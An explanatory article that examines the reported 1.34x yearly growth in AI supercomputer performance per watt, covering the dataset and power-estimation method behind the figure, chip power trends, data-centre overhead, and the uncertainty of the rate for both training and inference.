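# How fast AI supercomputers gain performance per watt, and what it means for power limits on AI scaling

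## What does the 1.3x figure measure, and how was it obtained?

An AI supercomputer is a large cluster of AI chips on a single campus, fast enough to train large AI models. AI chips are processors built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, and most are graphics processing units (GPUs). The biggest AI supercomputers draw as much electricity as a city, so their performance per watt affects both what AI costs and how large the machines can grow. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that performance per watt in the leading systems rose by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and early 2025. Over the same period, performance grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year and power demand roughly doubled each year.

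### Operations, bits and watts

The speed of such a machine is the number of floating-point operations it performs per second, or FLOP/s. One operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. NVIDIA's H100, the most common chip in large systems by mid-2024, has a peak of about 990 trillion FLOP/s. Pilz and colleagues calculated the peak of a whole system by multiplying the maker's figure for one chip by the number of chips. This is a theoretical maximum, which assumes that every arithmetic unit on every chip is busy in every cycle.

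A FLOP/s figure means little without its numerical precision, the number of bits (binary digits) used to store each value. Values stored in fewer bits are less precise, but they take up less memory and chips process them faster. For example, Epoch AI's dataset lists the chips in Colossus, a machine the AI company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, with a combined peak of 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 32 bits, 2.0 × 10^20 at 16 bits and 4.0 × 10^20 at 8 bits.

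AI developers moved their training runs from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers in the late 2010s and had partly moved to 8-bit by 2025. Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit performance for the headline figure because 92% of the systems in their analysis support it. Using 8-bit speed for a 2021 machine would have overstated its performance, since 8-bit training was not yet common. The rate depends on the precision used, and their other precision measures give rates from 1.26 to 1.51.

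A watt is one joule of energy per second, so dividing FLOP/s by watts gives operations per joule. This is why performance per watt is called energy efficiency. Large sites need megawatts (MW, millions of watts) or gigawatts (GW, billions of watts).

Thermal design power (TDP) is the manufacturer's figure for the most power a chip will draw. In *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?*, Mytton gives the H100's TDP as 700 W and stresses that this is a maximum. NVIDIA's server with eight H100s has a maximum of 10,200 W, well above the chips' combined 5,600 W, because its ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards also need power.

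Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, covers what happens outside the servers. It is facility power divided by IT power. IT power feeds the computing equipment, and facility power adds the cooling and the losses in converting electricity from one voltage to another. At a PUE of 1.10 a site draws 110 W for every 100 W that reaches the computers, and the ideal is 1.0. (The main text of Pilz and colleagues prints this quotient upside down. Their appendix has the correct form, and so do their calculations.)

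### How the researchers found the systems

No suitable public list of AI supercomputers existed. The Top500 supercomputer ranking relies on owners to volunteer benchmark results, and companies have little reason to take a costly machine away from paying work to run the benchmark. The benchmark also uses 64-bit arithmetic, which modern AI hardly needs.

The team searched the web through Google's search interface, running queries such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" for each 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to extract the names and chip counts of any systems mentioned, then removed duplicates, which left about 2,500 candidates. People then checked these by hand. The team added entries from the Top500, Epoch AI's database of notable AI models, the MLPerf benchmark results and a site that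 lists GPUs for rent, while two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. The resulting dataset had 501 systems from 2019 to 2025 and 225 older ones.

To be included in the dataset, a system had to contain chips suited to AI training and reach at least 1% of the performance of the most powerful AI supercomputer known at the time. In March 2025, Colossus led with 200,000 chips of the H100 family, so the threshold was equivalent to 2,000 H100s. Under Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), an upgrade gets its own entry if it raises performance by more than 20% or replaces most of the chips. Colossus therefore appears twice, with 100,000 chips in September 2024 and with 200,000 in February 2025.

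Pilz and colleagues started with a list of 825 entries and removed 99 that fell outside the definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might have spanned several sites, 15 of doubtful existence and 113 that were still plans. Of the remaining 470, 389 began operating in 2019 or later. The growth rates come from 57 of these, the "leading systems" of the headline result, which ranked among the ten most powerful known in the world, by 16-bit performance, when they began operating. Each system is counted once, at its starting date, so the trend describes the newest large machines rather than all hardware in use.

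The researchers estimate that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the coverage is uneven. It includes 20–37% of all H100s made by the end of 2024 but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, the chips that Google designs for its own use. It has 43% of Meta's computing capacity and none of Apple's. These gaps would be a serious problem for estimating the world's total computing power, but they seem less serious for efficiency, because two clusters of the same chip have nearly the same performance per watt whatever their size. Adding a missing H100 cluster would hardly change the trend, but adding the missing TPU clusters could, so the result best describes systems built mostly from NVIDIA chips.

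Epoch AI later renamed the dataset "GPU Clusters" and has since replaced it with a database of AI data centres. Colossus is no longer the largest site.

### From chips to watts

Owners seldom publish the power needs of their machines. Reported figures were available for about 15% of the systems in the dataset, and Pilz and colleagues estimated the rest with a formula:

Peak power = chip TDP × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

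The factor of 2.03 accounts for all the other computing hardware (ordinary processors, network switches and storage). The researchers derived it from the specifications of NVIDIA's H100 server and applied it to every system, regardless of which chips the system used. For PUE, they took the yearly averages for American data centres from a 2024 government-commissioned report and subtracted 0.29, the gap in 2023 between specialised AI facilities and data centres in general. This gives a PUE of 1.22 for 2019, falling to 1.10 for 2025.

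Colossus, for example, has 200,000 chips at 700 W each, for a total of 140 MW. Multiplying by 2.03 for the other hardware gives 284 MW, and multiplying by 1.10 for cooling and conversion losses gives about 312 MW, the average draw of about 250,000 American households. Dividing the peak performance of Colossus, 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP/s, by 312 million watts gives about 6.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s per watt, or 630 billion operations per joule.

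The number of chips appears in both the performance and the power, so it cancels:

Efficiency = (chip FLOP/s ÷ chip TDP) ÷ (2.03 × PUE)

For systems whose power comes from the formula, efficiency can improve over time only if the chips deliver more FLOP/s per watt of TDP or the PUE falls. The PUE fell from 1.22 to 1.10 over six years, which adds less than 2% a year to efficiency. Nearly all of the remaining gain has to come from better chips, which agrees with the researchers' interpretation that efficiency jumps with each new generation of chips. This result is partly built into the method, because the formula fixes the multiplier at 2.03 and so cannot capture savings in switches or storage that happened independently of the chips.

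The exact size of the multiplier has little effect on the growth rate, because changing it scales every estimated power figure by the same proportion. Epoch AI later lowered it to 1.82, the ratio of the server's 10,200 W to the 5,600 W of its eight chips. This reduces Colossus's estimated power from 312 MW to 280 MW and raises its efficiency to 7.1 × 10^11 FLOP/s per watt.

The table applies the same division to four machines that each led the field at some point. The performance and power figures come from Pilz and colleagues, with the unrounded estimate used for Colossus.

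| System | Leading in | Main chip | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | Peak power | FLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit (Oak Ridge National Laboratory) | June 2019 | NVIDIA V100 | 3.46 × 10^18 | 13 MW | 2.7 × 10^11 |
| Frontier (Oak Ridge National Laboratory) | June 2022 | AMD MI250X | 1.44 × 10^19 | 40 MW | 3.6 × 10^11 |
| Meta GenAI 2024a | June 2024 | NVIDIA H100 | 2.43 × 10^19 | 40 MW | 6.1 × 10^11 |
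| Colossus (xAI) | March 2025 | NVIDIA H100 and H200 | 1.98 × 10^20 | 312 MW | 6.3 × 10^11 |

Colossus has eight times the performance of Meta's cluster and almost the same efficiency, since both run on chips of the same generation.

### From 57 systems to one rate

To turn a scatter of systems into a yearly rate, the researchers used a log-linear regression. If a quantity grows by the same factor every year, its graph curves upwards ever more steeply. Its logarithm, however, rises by the same amount every year, which makes a straight line. So one takes the logarithm of each system's efficiency, plots it against the date on which the system began operating, and finds the straight line that passes closest to all the points:

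ln(efficiency) = a + b × time in years

The slope b is the yearly increase in the logarithm, so e^b gives the yearly growth factor. Here the slope is about 0.293, and e^0.293 is about 1.34.

The starting dates are usually a little late, because the dataset generally uses the first date on which a source confirmed that the system was running. If the delay were similar for every system, it would shift the trend line later without changing its slope.

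For 16-bit arithmetic, efficiency grew by an estimated factor of 1.34 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43. At the central estimate, efficiency doubles in about 28 months, and a system of fixed performance needs about 25% less power each year, since 1 divided by 1.34 is 0.75. The interval corresponds to doubling times of 23 to 37 months. The difference compounds over six years, with efficiency multiplying by 3.8 at the low end of the interval and by 8.6 at the high end.

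The interval reflects how widely the points scatter around the line. It does not account for errors the points share, such as a missing class of chips or a multiplier that fits new servers better than old ones.

Growth between two well-known machines can differ greatly from the fitted rate. From Summit to Colossus, efficiency rose only about 2.4 times in six years, or roughly 15% a year, while the fitted line rises nearly sixfold over the same span. Summit was already running when 2019 began, so it is not among the 57 systems, and it seems to have been efficient for its time. The line starts from the systems that joined the top ten in 2019 and 2020. If it ends anywhere near Colossus, those early systems must on the whole have been much less efficient than Summit. Part of the measured growth therefore probably comes from less efficient early machines giving way to uniformly modern ones.

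The performance and power figures in the ratio are both theoretical peaks. The energy a real calculation uses depends on the speed a machine achieves and its average power draw, which both fall short of the peak. Pilz and colleagues assumed that training achieves about 40% of peak performance when they estimated how large a machine a training run needs. Epoch AI found that Top500 machines drew on average about 65% of their peak power while running the list's benchmark. If these shares held steady from 2019 to 2025, efficiency in practice grew at the same rate as theoretical efficiency, from a lower level. If chips became harder to keep busy as clusters grew, efficiency in practice grew more slowly. The dataset records neither achieved speed nor average draw, so the 1.34 applies to the capacity an owner has to install and power, and the energy used per calculation may have changed at a different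 rate.

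## Why does efficiency rise more slowly than performance?

Efficiency can keep pace with performance only if power stays flat, but power nearly doubled every year in the leading AI supercomputers. It rose because the supercomputers used more chips and because each chip drew more power than its predecessors.

### Two ways to split the same growth

A system's performance is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each chip. It is also the power the system draws multiplied by the operations it gets out of each joule. That gives two ways to split the same growth:

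Performance = number of chips × performance per chip

Performance = power × efficiency

Pilz and colleagues fitted a yearly growth factor to each of these quantities. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so a factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of the logarithms in its split.

| Quantity (16-bit) | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval | Logarithm | Share of growth |
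|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2.54× | 2.35–2.74 | 0.93 | |
| Number of chips | 1.60× | 1.45–1.78 | 0.47 | 50% |
| Performance per chip | 1.60× | 1.49–1.71 | 0.47 | 50% |
| Power | 1.95× | 1.77–2.15 | 0.67 | 70% |
| Efficiency | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43 | 0.29 | 30% |

About half of the growth in performance came from using more chips and half from using better ones. But about 70% of the growth came from using more power and only 30% from better efficiency, because a better chip usually needs more electricity too.

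The factors do not multiply exactly to 2.54. Chips times performance per chip gives 2.56, which is within rounding, but power times efficiency gives 2.61. The researchers fitted each rate separately. If every regression had used the same systems, the logarithms would have added up exactly, because they do for each machine. Missing data probably caused the mismatch. For example, Sunway OceanLight, the Chinese machine that led in June 2021, has a performance figure and a chip count but no power figure. The mismatch is too small to change the shares much. The confidence interval matters more, because it puts efficiency's share anywhere from about 24% to 38%.

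Company-owned systems relied even more on adding chips. Their chip count grew 1.82x a year and their performance per chip 1.50x, while their power grew 2.16x and their efficiency 1.27x. Efficiency therefore accounted for about 24% of their performance growth.

A rough calculation over a longer period supports this. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) compares AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model that took about 10^18 operations to train, with Google's 2023 Gemini Ultra, which took nearly 10^26, or about 100 million times as many. Liang estimates that a single chip might improve 1,000 to 10,000 times in a decade. Developers had to get the remaining factor of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 by linking more chips together and running them for longer.

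### Each new chip draws more power

The two splits describe the same machines, so together they show what happened to the power behind each chip:

Power per chip = performance per chip ÷ efficiency = 1.60 ÷ 1.34 ≈ 1.2

Dividing the growth in power by the growth in chip count (1.95 ÷ 1.60) also gives about 1.2. At that rate, the power per chip, including its share of the power for servers, network and cooling, triples in about six years.

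About 50% of performance growth came from more chips, 19% from more power per chip and 31% from more operations per joule. So roughly two-fifths of the growth in performance per chip came from higher power use.

The same pattern appears in the specifications of successive NVIDIA chips. The speeds below are "dense", meaning they exclude a feature that doubles the advertised speed when half the values are zero. A TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second.

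| Chip | Year | Dense 16-bit TFLOP/s | TDP | TFLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 300 W | 0.42 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 W | 0.78 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 700 W | 1.41 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | 2,250 | 1,100 W | 2.05 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 2,300 W | 1.74 |

The figures for the B300 and Rubin, the two newest chips in the table, are less certain than the others. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues inferred the B300's power from the specifications of an eight-chip server in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), and the table's 16-bit speed for the chip is half the 8-bit speed they list. A chart in MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) gives the B300's power as 1,400 W, which would cut its efficiency to about 1.6 if the speed were unchanged. Power ratings for this generation depend on the server. Sun lists the earlier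 B200 at 1,000 W in a standard server and at up to 1,200 W when NVIDIA packages it with an ordinary processor. Rubin's speed comes from NVIDIA and its power from MUFG's chart.

From the V100 to the H100, speed rose 7.9-fold, TDP 2.3-fold and efficiency 3.4-fold. On a log scale, efficiency accounted for about 60% of the gain in speed, close to its share of the per-chip gain in the supercomputer data. From the H100 to Rubin, speed rose another fourfold, but TDP rose 3.3-fold and efficiency only 1.2-fold. On these figures, higher power accounts for about 85% of the latest gain in 16-bit speed.

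That comparison understates Rubin's efficiency, because NVIDIA has focused on improving performance at lower precisions. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, but Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Its 8-bit efficiency is about 7.6 TFLOP/s per watt, compared with 2.8 for the H100. Developers who still train in 16-bit get little of this benefit.

Chip power used to rise more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues put NVIDIA's first data centre GPU, from 2007, at 171 W. The V100 followed ten years later at 300 W, an increase of less than 6% a year. From the V100 to the B300, power rose by about 18% a year. One reason for the slower growth before the V100 was that the standard slot for plug-in cards can deliver only about 300 W. Going beyond that requires special power supplies and cabling, which buyers of large AI systems have been willing to install.

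Competition also pushes power up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, NVIDIA raised Rubin's power rating from 1,800 W to 2,300 W to allow faster clock speeds and more memory bandwidth. A faster clock generally needs a higher voltage, so chips tend to use more energy per operation as clock speed rises.

Measured growth in performance per chip also depends on what counts as one chip. Manufacturing equipment limits the size of a single piece of silicon, and since the Blackwell generation NVIDIA has joined two pieces in one package and sold them as one GPU. Per piece of silicon, the B300 draws about 550 W, less than an H100. Counting the pieces separately would attribute some of the growth to more chips instead of better chips. It wouldn't change the split between power and efficiency, so that split is more reliable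 for estimating electricity needs.

### What lowers the energy of an operation

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off. Each switch moves electric charge, which takes roughly CV² of energy, where C is the capacitance (how much charge the transistor holds per volt) and V is the voltage. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) calculate that one of today's best transistors uses 30 to 50 attojoules per switch. An attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule.

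The basic step in AI arithmetic is a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It takes thousands of switching events, and Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that it uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in logic circuits alone. Dividing a whole chip's TDP by its peak speed gives its energy per operation. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so at 16 bits each one used about 4.8 picojoules on the V100 and 1.4 on the H100.

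Smaller transistors explain part of this fall. They have less capacitance, so each switch takes less energy.

Specialised matrix units explain another part. For each multiplication, an ordinary processor core spends energy fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting the numbers it needs. NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, which first appeared in the V100, spread that overhead over many multiplications. The original version multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices in one step, which takes 64 multiply-accumulates. Later versions handle larger matrices. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that Tensor Cores, together with hardware support for 16-bit numbers introduced a year earlier, raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. A chipmaker can make each of these changes only once. Enlarging the matrix units brings further savings, but they shrink each time because less overhead remains.

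Lower precision saves energy because shorter numbers take fewer transistors to multiply and create less memory traffic. The 1.34 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, so it excludes this saving. Further savings are limited because chips already support 4-bit arithmetic, and Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that developers can keep cutting bits at the recent pace.

### What keeps the energy cost up

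Until the mid-2000s, chipmakers lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, kept the power of a chip of a given size roughly constant. The end of Dennard scaling largely explains why chips now draw more power with each generation.

In an idealised generation, every dimension shrinks to 0.7 of its former length, so twice as many transistors fit on the chip. Each transistor's capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value. If the voltage falls by the same proportion, the energy per switch drops to 0.7 × 0.7², or about 0.34, of its old value. Twice as many transistors then use about 70% of the old power at the same clock speed, so the chip can run faster without using more power than before.

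If the voltage stays the same, the energy per switch drops only to 0.7 of its previous value. Twice as many transistors at the same clock speed then use 1.4 times the power. The chip does twice the work, but its efficiency rises by a factor of only about 1.4.

Mamaluy and colleagues say that voltage has effectively stopped falling, while capacitance still shrinks. Voltage is hard to lower further because a transistor must pass a strong current when on and almost none when off. At lower voltages, designers must accept either slower switching or more leakage.

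Moving data is the other large use of energy. According to Mamaluy and colleagues, fetching a single number from memory can take up to hundreds of picojoules, far more than the arithmetic performed on it. Chips reduce the energy per operation by using each number many times. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations and involves 3n² numbers, counting both inputs and the answer, which is 2n/3 operations per number. For n = 4,096, this is about 2,700, so if the chip moves each number only once, using 300 picojoules each time, data movement adds only about 0.1 picojoules to each operation.

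Generating text is less favourable because a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, multiplying its large matrices by a single column of numbers for each token. Each matrix value fetched from memory is therefore used in just one multiply-accumulate. Operators can process many users' requests together so that each fetch serves them all, but this does not always provide enough arithmetic per fetch. When it does not, memory traffic accounts for most of the energy used, and better arithmetic units save little.

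Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that in the fastest NVIDIA chips of each year from 2007 to 2025, 16-bit speed grew by 69% a year, but memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the chip, grew by only 30% a year and bandwidth per watt by 19%. Each generation therefore has to reuse its data more than the last to keep its arithmetic units busy. Peak efficiency figures capture this problem only in part, because they include the memory's power rating but are calculated as if the arithmetic units never wait for data.

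Larger clusters add traffic between chips. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that networking's share of American data centres' electricity use rose from 3.4% in 2018 to 4.5% in 2024, and attributes part of the increase to InfiniBand, a fast type of network common in AI clusters. The share is still small, but it covers only equipment outside the servers, so it excludes the links between chips in the same server.

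### Chips and buildings

Reductions in data center overhead, such as cooling, have contributed little to the trend. The assumed fall in PUE (the ratio of total facility power to IT equipment power) from 1.22 to 1.10 accounts for only about 6% of the total improvement in efficiency. Eliminating the remaining overhead (a PUE of 1.0) would raise efficiency by a one-time 10%, equal to about four months of progress at 1.34x per year.

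Even that small contribution may be an overestimate. Smith and colleagues estimate that American AI facilities had an average PUE of 1.145 in 2024 and expect it to fall only to 1.136 by 2030. For all American data centres, they estimate a larger fall, from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024, but attribute it mainly to computing moving into the most efficient kinds of building, those with liquid-cooled AI servers. Pilz and colleagues based their AI figures on that overall average, so they count a shift towards AI facilities as an improvement within those facilities. If the PUE of AI facilities had stayed flat, the 1.34 would become about 1.32.

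In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated where the power goes in a large AI data centre running at full load. The estimate uses NVIDIA's designs for systems built from its GB200, a Blackwell-generation product:

| Use | Multiplier | Share of facility power |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1.00 | 41% |
| Other parts of the servers | × 1.53 | 22% |
| Network switches and other computing equipment | × 1.14 | 9% |
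| Cooling, conversion losses and lighting | × 1.40 | 29% |

The multipliers combine to 2.44, so a site needs 2.44 W for every watt of GPU power. The last multiplier, 1.40, is a "peak PUE", which Epoch AI calculated for a site at full load. The usual PUE is an average over a year, so it can be much lower. An owner needs the peak value to size the grid connection, but the annual average is better for estimating electricity consumption.

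This breakdown shows why more efficient GPUs alone may not raise a site's efficiency by the same amount. Suppose a new GPU did the same work for half the power, while the other computing equipment drew as much as before. Cooling and conversion losses would shrink along with the total, but the site's efficiency would rise by only 40%, rather than doubling. To get the full gain, manufacturers have to improve the processors, memory and switches around the GPU at the same pace.

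Newer sites may use a smaller share of their power for cooling. MUFG expects data centres built for Rubin chips to deliver more than 90% of their power to computing equipment, or a PUE below about 1.11. These sites pipe liquid directly to the chips, and NVIDIA specifies an inlet temperature of 45 °C, which is warm enough to reduce the need for refrigeration.

Owners can also fit more chips into a given power supply without making any of them more efficient. NVIDIA lists a maximum of 227 kW for a rack of 72 Rubin chips, or about 3,150 W per chip. Its specification for a 100 MW site has 40,000 chips, which leaves 2,500 W for each. The design relies on software that shifts power between racks, since they rarely all need their maximum at once. If the 100 MW includes cooling, the site has a nominal 16-bit efficiency of 1.6 TFLOP/s per watt, about 2.5 times that of Colossus. If efficiency is instead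 calculated from the rack's full rating and a PUE of 1.10, it is only about 1.8 times that of Colossus. The difference comes from planning for chips that do not all run at full power together, and the energy per operation stays the same.

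## Is the true rate higher or lower than 1.3x?

Pilz and colleagues also fitted the trend at other numerical precisions and for company-owned systems alone. Compounded over six years, their highest rate gives about three times the gain of their lowest.

| Leading systems | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners, 8-bit | 1.26× | 36 months | 4.0× |
| Company-owned, 16-bit | 1.27× | 35 months | 4.2× |
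| All owners, 16-bit (the headline figure) | 1.34× | 28 months | 5.8× |
| All owners, fastest precision each system supports | 1.51× | 20 months | 12× |

### Precision and ownership

The 1.51 rate is based on the fastest arithmetic each system's chips offer at 32, 16 or 8 bits. Some early machines have nothing faster than 16-bit, while a cluster of H100s is counted at its 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed for the same watts. One doubling spread over six years adds about 12% a year, and 1.34 × 1.12 is 1.50, so the switch to 8-bit can explain nearly all of the gap between 1.34 and 1.51. Comparing only 8-bit speeds removes the effect of the switch and gives a rate of 1.26.

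Developers who moved their training to 8-bit got more work from each joule, so for them 1.51x fairly describes past gains. It is a poor basis for a forecast because current chips already support 4-bit arithmetic, which leaves only two more halvings, and the second would leave a single bit, which can take just two values. Halving the precision also doubles speed only if every operation runs at the lower precision. If half of the operations stay at 16 bits while the rest move to 8, the total time falls only to three-quarters, and speed rises by a third.

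The choice of precision matters even more for the latest chips. From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, NVIDIA's speed figures and the chips' power ratings imply that efficiency grew about 5% a year at 16 bits and 28% a year at 8 bits. Extending the 16-bit measure to 2026 with these chips would therefore suggest that progress had nearly stopped, while the 8-bit measure would show it continuing at about the old pace.

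The rate of 1.27 for company-owned supercomputers is within the headline figure's 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43, so the difference may be noise. The lower rate still deserves some weight in forecasts, because companies owned about 80% of the computing performance in the dataset by 2025 and now build the largest machines.

### The power estimates

About 85% of the power figures come from the formula, which uses a fixed multiplier of 2.03, so the finding that better chips drove nearly all of the improvement is partly a result of the formula itself.

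Summit, the leading machine of 2019, allows a rough test of the formula. It had 27,648 V100 chips rated at 300 W each, or 8.3 MW. Multiplying by 2.03 and by the 2019 PUE of 1.22 gives 20.5 MW, which is 58% more than the 13 MW in the dataset. Even if the 13 MW leaves out cooling, it is still below the formula's 16.8 MW for the computing equipment alone. With the formula's 20.5 MW for Summit, the estimated efficiency gain from Summit to Colossus would be 3.8-fold instead of 2.4-fold.

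If the formula overstated the power of other early machines by as much and was right about the latest ones, the true trend would be about 1.24x a year. One government supercomputer is weak evidence for that, but it shows how an error that changes over time could distort the growth rate.

Data from newer hardware suggest the true rate may be higher. Epoch AI's breakdown of a site with GB200 systems implies 1.74 W of total computing power draw for every watt of GPU power, compared with the formula's 2.03 W. If the true ratio had fallen from 2.03 to 1.74 over six years, efficiency would have grown 2–3% a year faster than the formula indicates, or about 1.37x a year.

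A high correlation between estimated and reported power would not show that the 1.3x rate is right. The systems range from around a megawatt to 300 MW, so any formula that multiplies by the number of chips will put them in roughly the right order. The correlation could be close to 1 even if every early estimate were 50% too high. A better test would be to check whether the ratio of reported to estimated power changes from year to year. But governments disclose more about their machines than companies do, so the systems with reported figures may not be typical of company clusters.

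### Supercomputers and individual chips

The Top500 list provides a comparison that does not rely on the formula. Benhari and colleagues (2024), cited by Pilz and colleagues, found that the most efficient machine on the list delivered 4.5 × 10^9 FLOP/s per watt in 2013 and 6.5 × 10^10 in 2023, a 14-fold rise, or 1.31x a year.

The rates of 1.31 and 1.34 are close partly by luck. The Top500 benchmark uses 64-bit arithmetic, and less than half of the decade overlaps with the AI study. Benhari and colleagues also followed the most efficient machines, while the AI study followed the most powerful. This last difference may matter little, since Pilz and colleagues note that the median machine in the Top500 data closely tracks the most efficient one. The comparison makes a rate near 1.3 more believable for large computers in general, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 1.26 from 1.34 for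 AI systems.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in AI hardware at roughly 40% a year, which is also within the interval around 1.34. NVIDIA's main data centre chips improved more slowly, by about 28% a year at 16 bits from the V100 in 2017 to the H100 in 2022. The result therefore seems to depend a good deal on which chips and years the fit includes.

### The record sites of 2024–2026

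The AI study ends in early 2025, and more recent figures seem at first to show faster progress. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site grew 3.3-fold a year between August 2024 and May 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 implies an efficiency gain of 1.43x a year.

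The two series do not match well enough to support that number. Computing capacity is measured at 8-bit precision, so it should be compared with the earlier 8-bit rate of 1.26, which makes the apparent acceleration larger. The power record includes only IT power, so it leaves out any change in cooling. Epoch AI also published the trends three months apart, computing in June 2026 and power in September. The site with the most computing capacity is not always the one with the most power, so dividing one record by the other can mix figures from two different sites.

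More seriously, the calculation is partly circular. For most sites, Epoch AI estimates the power capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, then multiplies it by the efficiency of the chips the company is most likely to use to get the computing capacity. Dividing that computing capacity by the power just returns the assumed chip efficiency. Colossus 1 and its successor Colossus 2 are exceptions, because their owner disclosed the types and numbers of chips.

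The growth rates are also uncertain. Epoch AI reran its analysis 1,000 times with random errors added to the capacities and dates, and 90% of the results fell between 2.3x and 5.1x a year. Dividing these by the 2.3x growth in power gives efficiency growth between 1x (no gain) and 2.2x a year. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because an error in a site's power usually affects its estimated computing capacity in the same direction.

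Records also come in steps, so a fit over 21 months is sensitive to when it ends. By November 2026 Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents (each the 8-bit performance of one H100), about twice the record of late May. Epoch AI had expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so a fit made just before then would give slower growth than one made in late 2026.

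Individual sites do not always follow the trend either. Epoch AI lists the Amazon site at New Carlisle, which the AI company Anthropic uses, at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 GW, or about 1,570 W per H100-equivalent. Colossus 1 needed about 1,500 W in early 2025, when it had 200,000 chips and drew about 300 MW. Both figures cover the whole facility, not only the computing equipment, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains.

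New Carlisle reached this size about 13 months after Colossus 1 reached 200,000 chips. If efficiency had improved 1.34x a year, New Carlisle would have needed only about 760 MW. The most likely explanation is the choice of chips, since Amazon designs its own and a buyer may accept lower efficiency for a lower price or earlier delivery. Both of New Carlisle's figures are rough, so the 5% gap between the sites means little. Rough figures are less likely to explain the lack of any visible gain, which shows that a newer, larger site isn't always more efficient than an older one.

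### Useful work per watt

All of these rates use theoretical peaks. Efficiency in practice also depends on utilisation, the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves:

Useful efficiency = peak efficiency × utilisation ÷ share of peak power drawn

With the earlier figures of 40% utilisation and 65% power draw, useful efficiency is about 62% of the theoretical figure. For Colossus, that would be about 390 billion operations per joule instead of 630 billion.

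Utilisation would have to change a lot to alter a six-year trend much. If the share of power drawn stayed the same, a fall in utilisation from 40% to 35% over the six years would lower the annual improvement from 1.34x to 1.31x, and a rise from 40% to 50% would raise it to 1.39x. For training, the trend in theoretical performance per watt is therefore probably a reasonable guide to the trend in practice.

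It is a much worse guide for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, because memory often sets the pace:

Achievable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Suppose a chip can perform 1,000 trillion operations per second and its memory delivers 3 trillion bytes per second. The chip needs about 333 operations for every byte to stay fully busy. When a model generates text at 16 bits, each stored value takes two bytes and is used in two operations per request. That is one operation per byte, so a chip that handles one request at a time runs at 0.3% of its peak. Handling about 333 requests together would bring it to full speed.

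Memory capacity often prevents this. For each conversation, the chip stores intermediate results in a KV cache so it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. If the cache takes 100 kilobytes per token, a conversation of 100,000 tokens fills 10 gigabytes, and a chip with 80 gigabytes to spare can hold only eight of them. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling software tools, often build up conversations this long. The trade newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that this can force operators to move part of the cache to slower memory or to disks.

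According to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), the amount of computing an agent needs relative to memory bandwidth and capacity differs substantially between uses, such as chatbots and operating a computer, and between model designs. No single number can therefore describe a chip's efficiency at inference.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that gains in inference performance can be much larger than FLOP/s figures suggest. Epoch AI built an Inference Performance Index to capture these gains. Li (2026) uses it in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* to compare chips by their memory and the communication between them, as well as by FLOP/s. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li combined the index with chip sales data and found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity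 had grown 2.6-fold.

Most of that growth could have come from buying more chips, so 4.6 doesn't measure efficiency. But if both numbers cover the same chips, they also cover the same power, which cancels when one is divided by the other. The growth factor for inference capacity per watt is then about 1.8 times the factor for 8-bit computing per watt. If 8-bit computing per watt grew by a factor of 1.26 to 1.43, inference capacity per watt grew by a factor of about 2.2 to 2.5.

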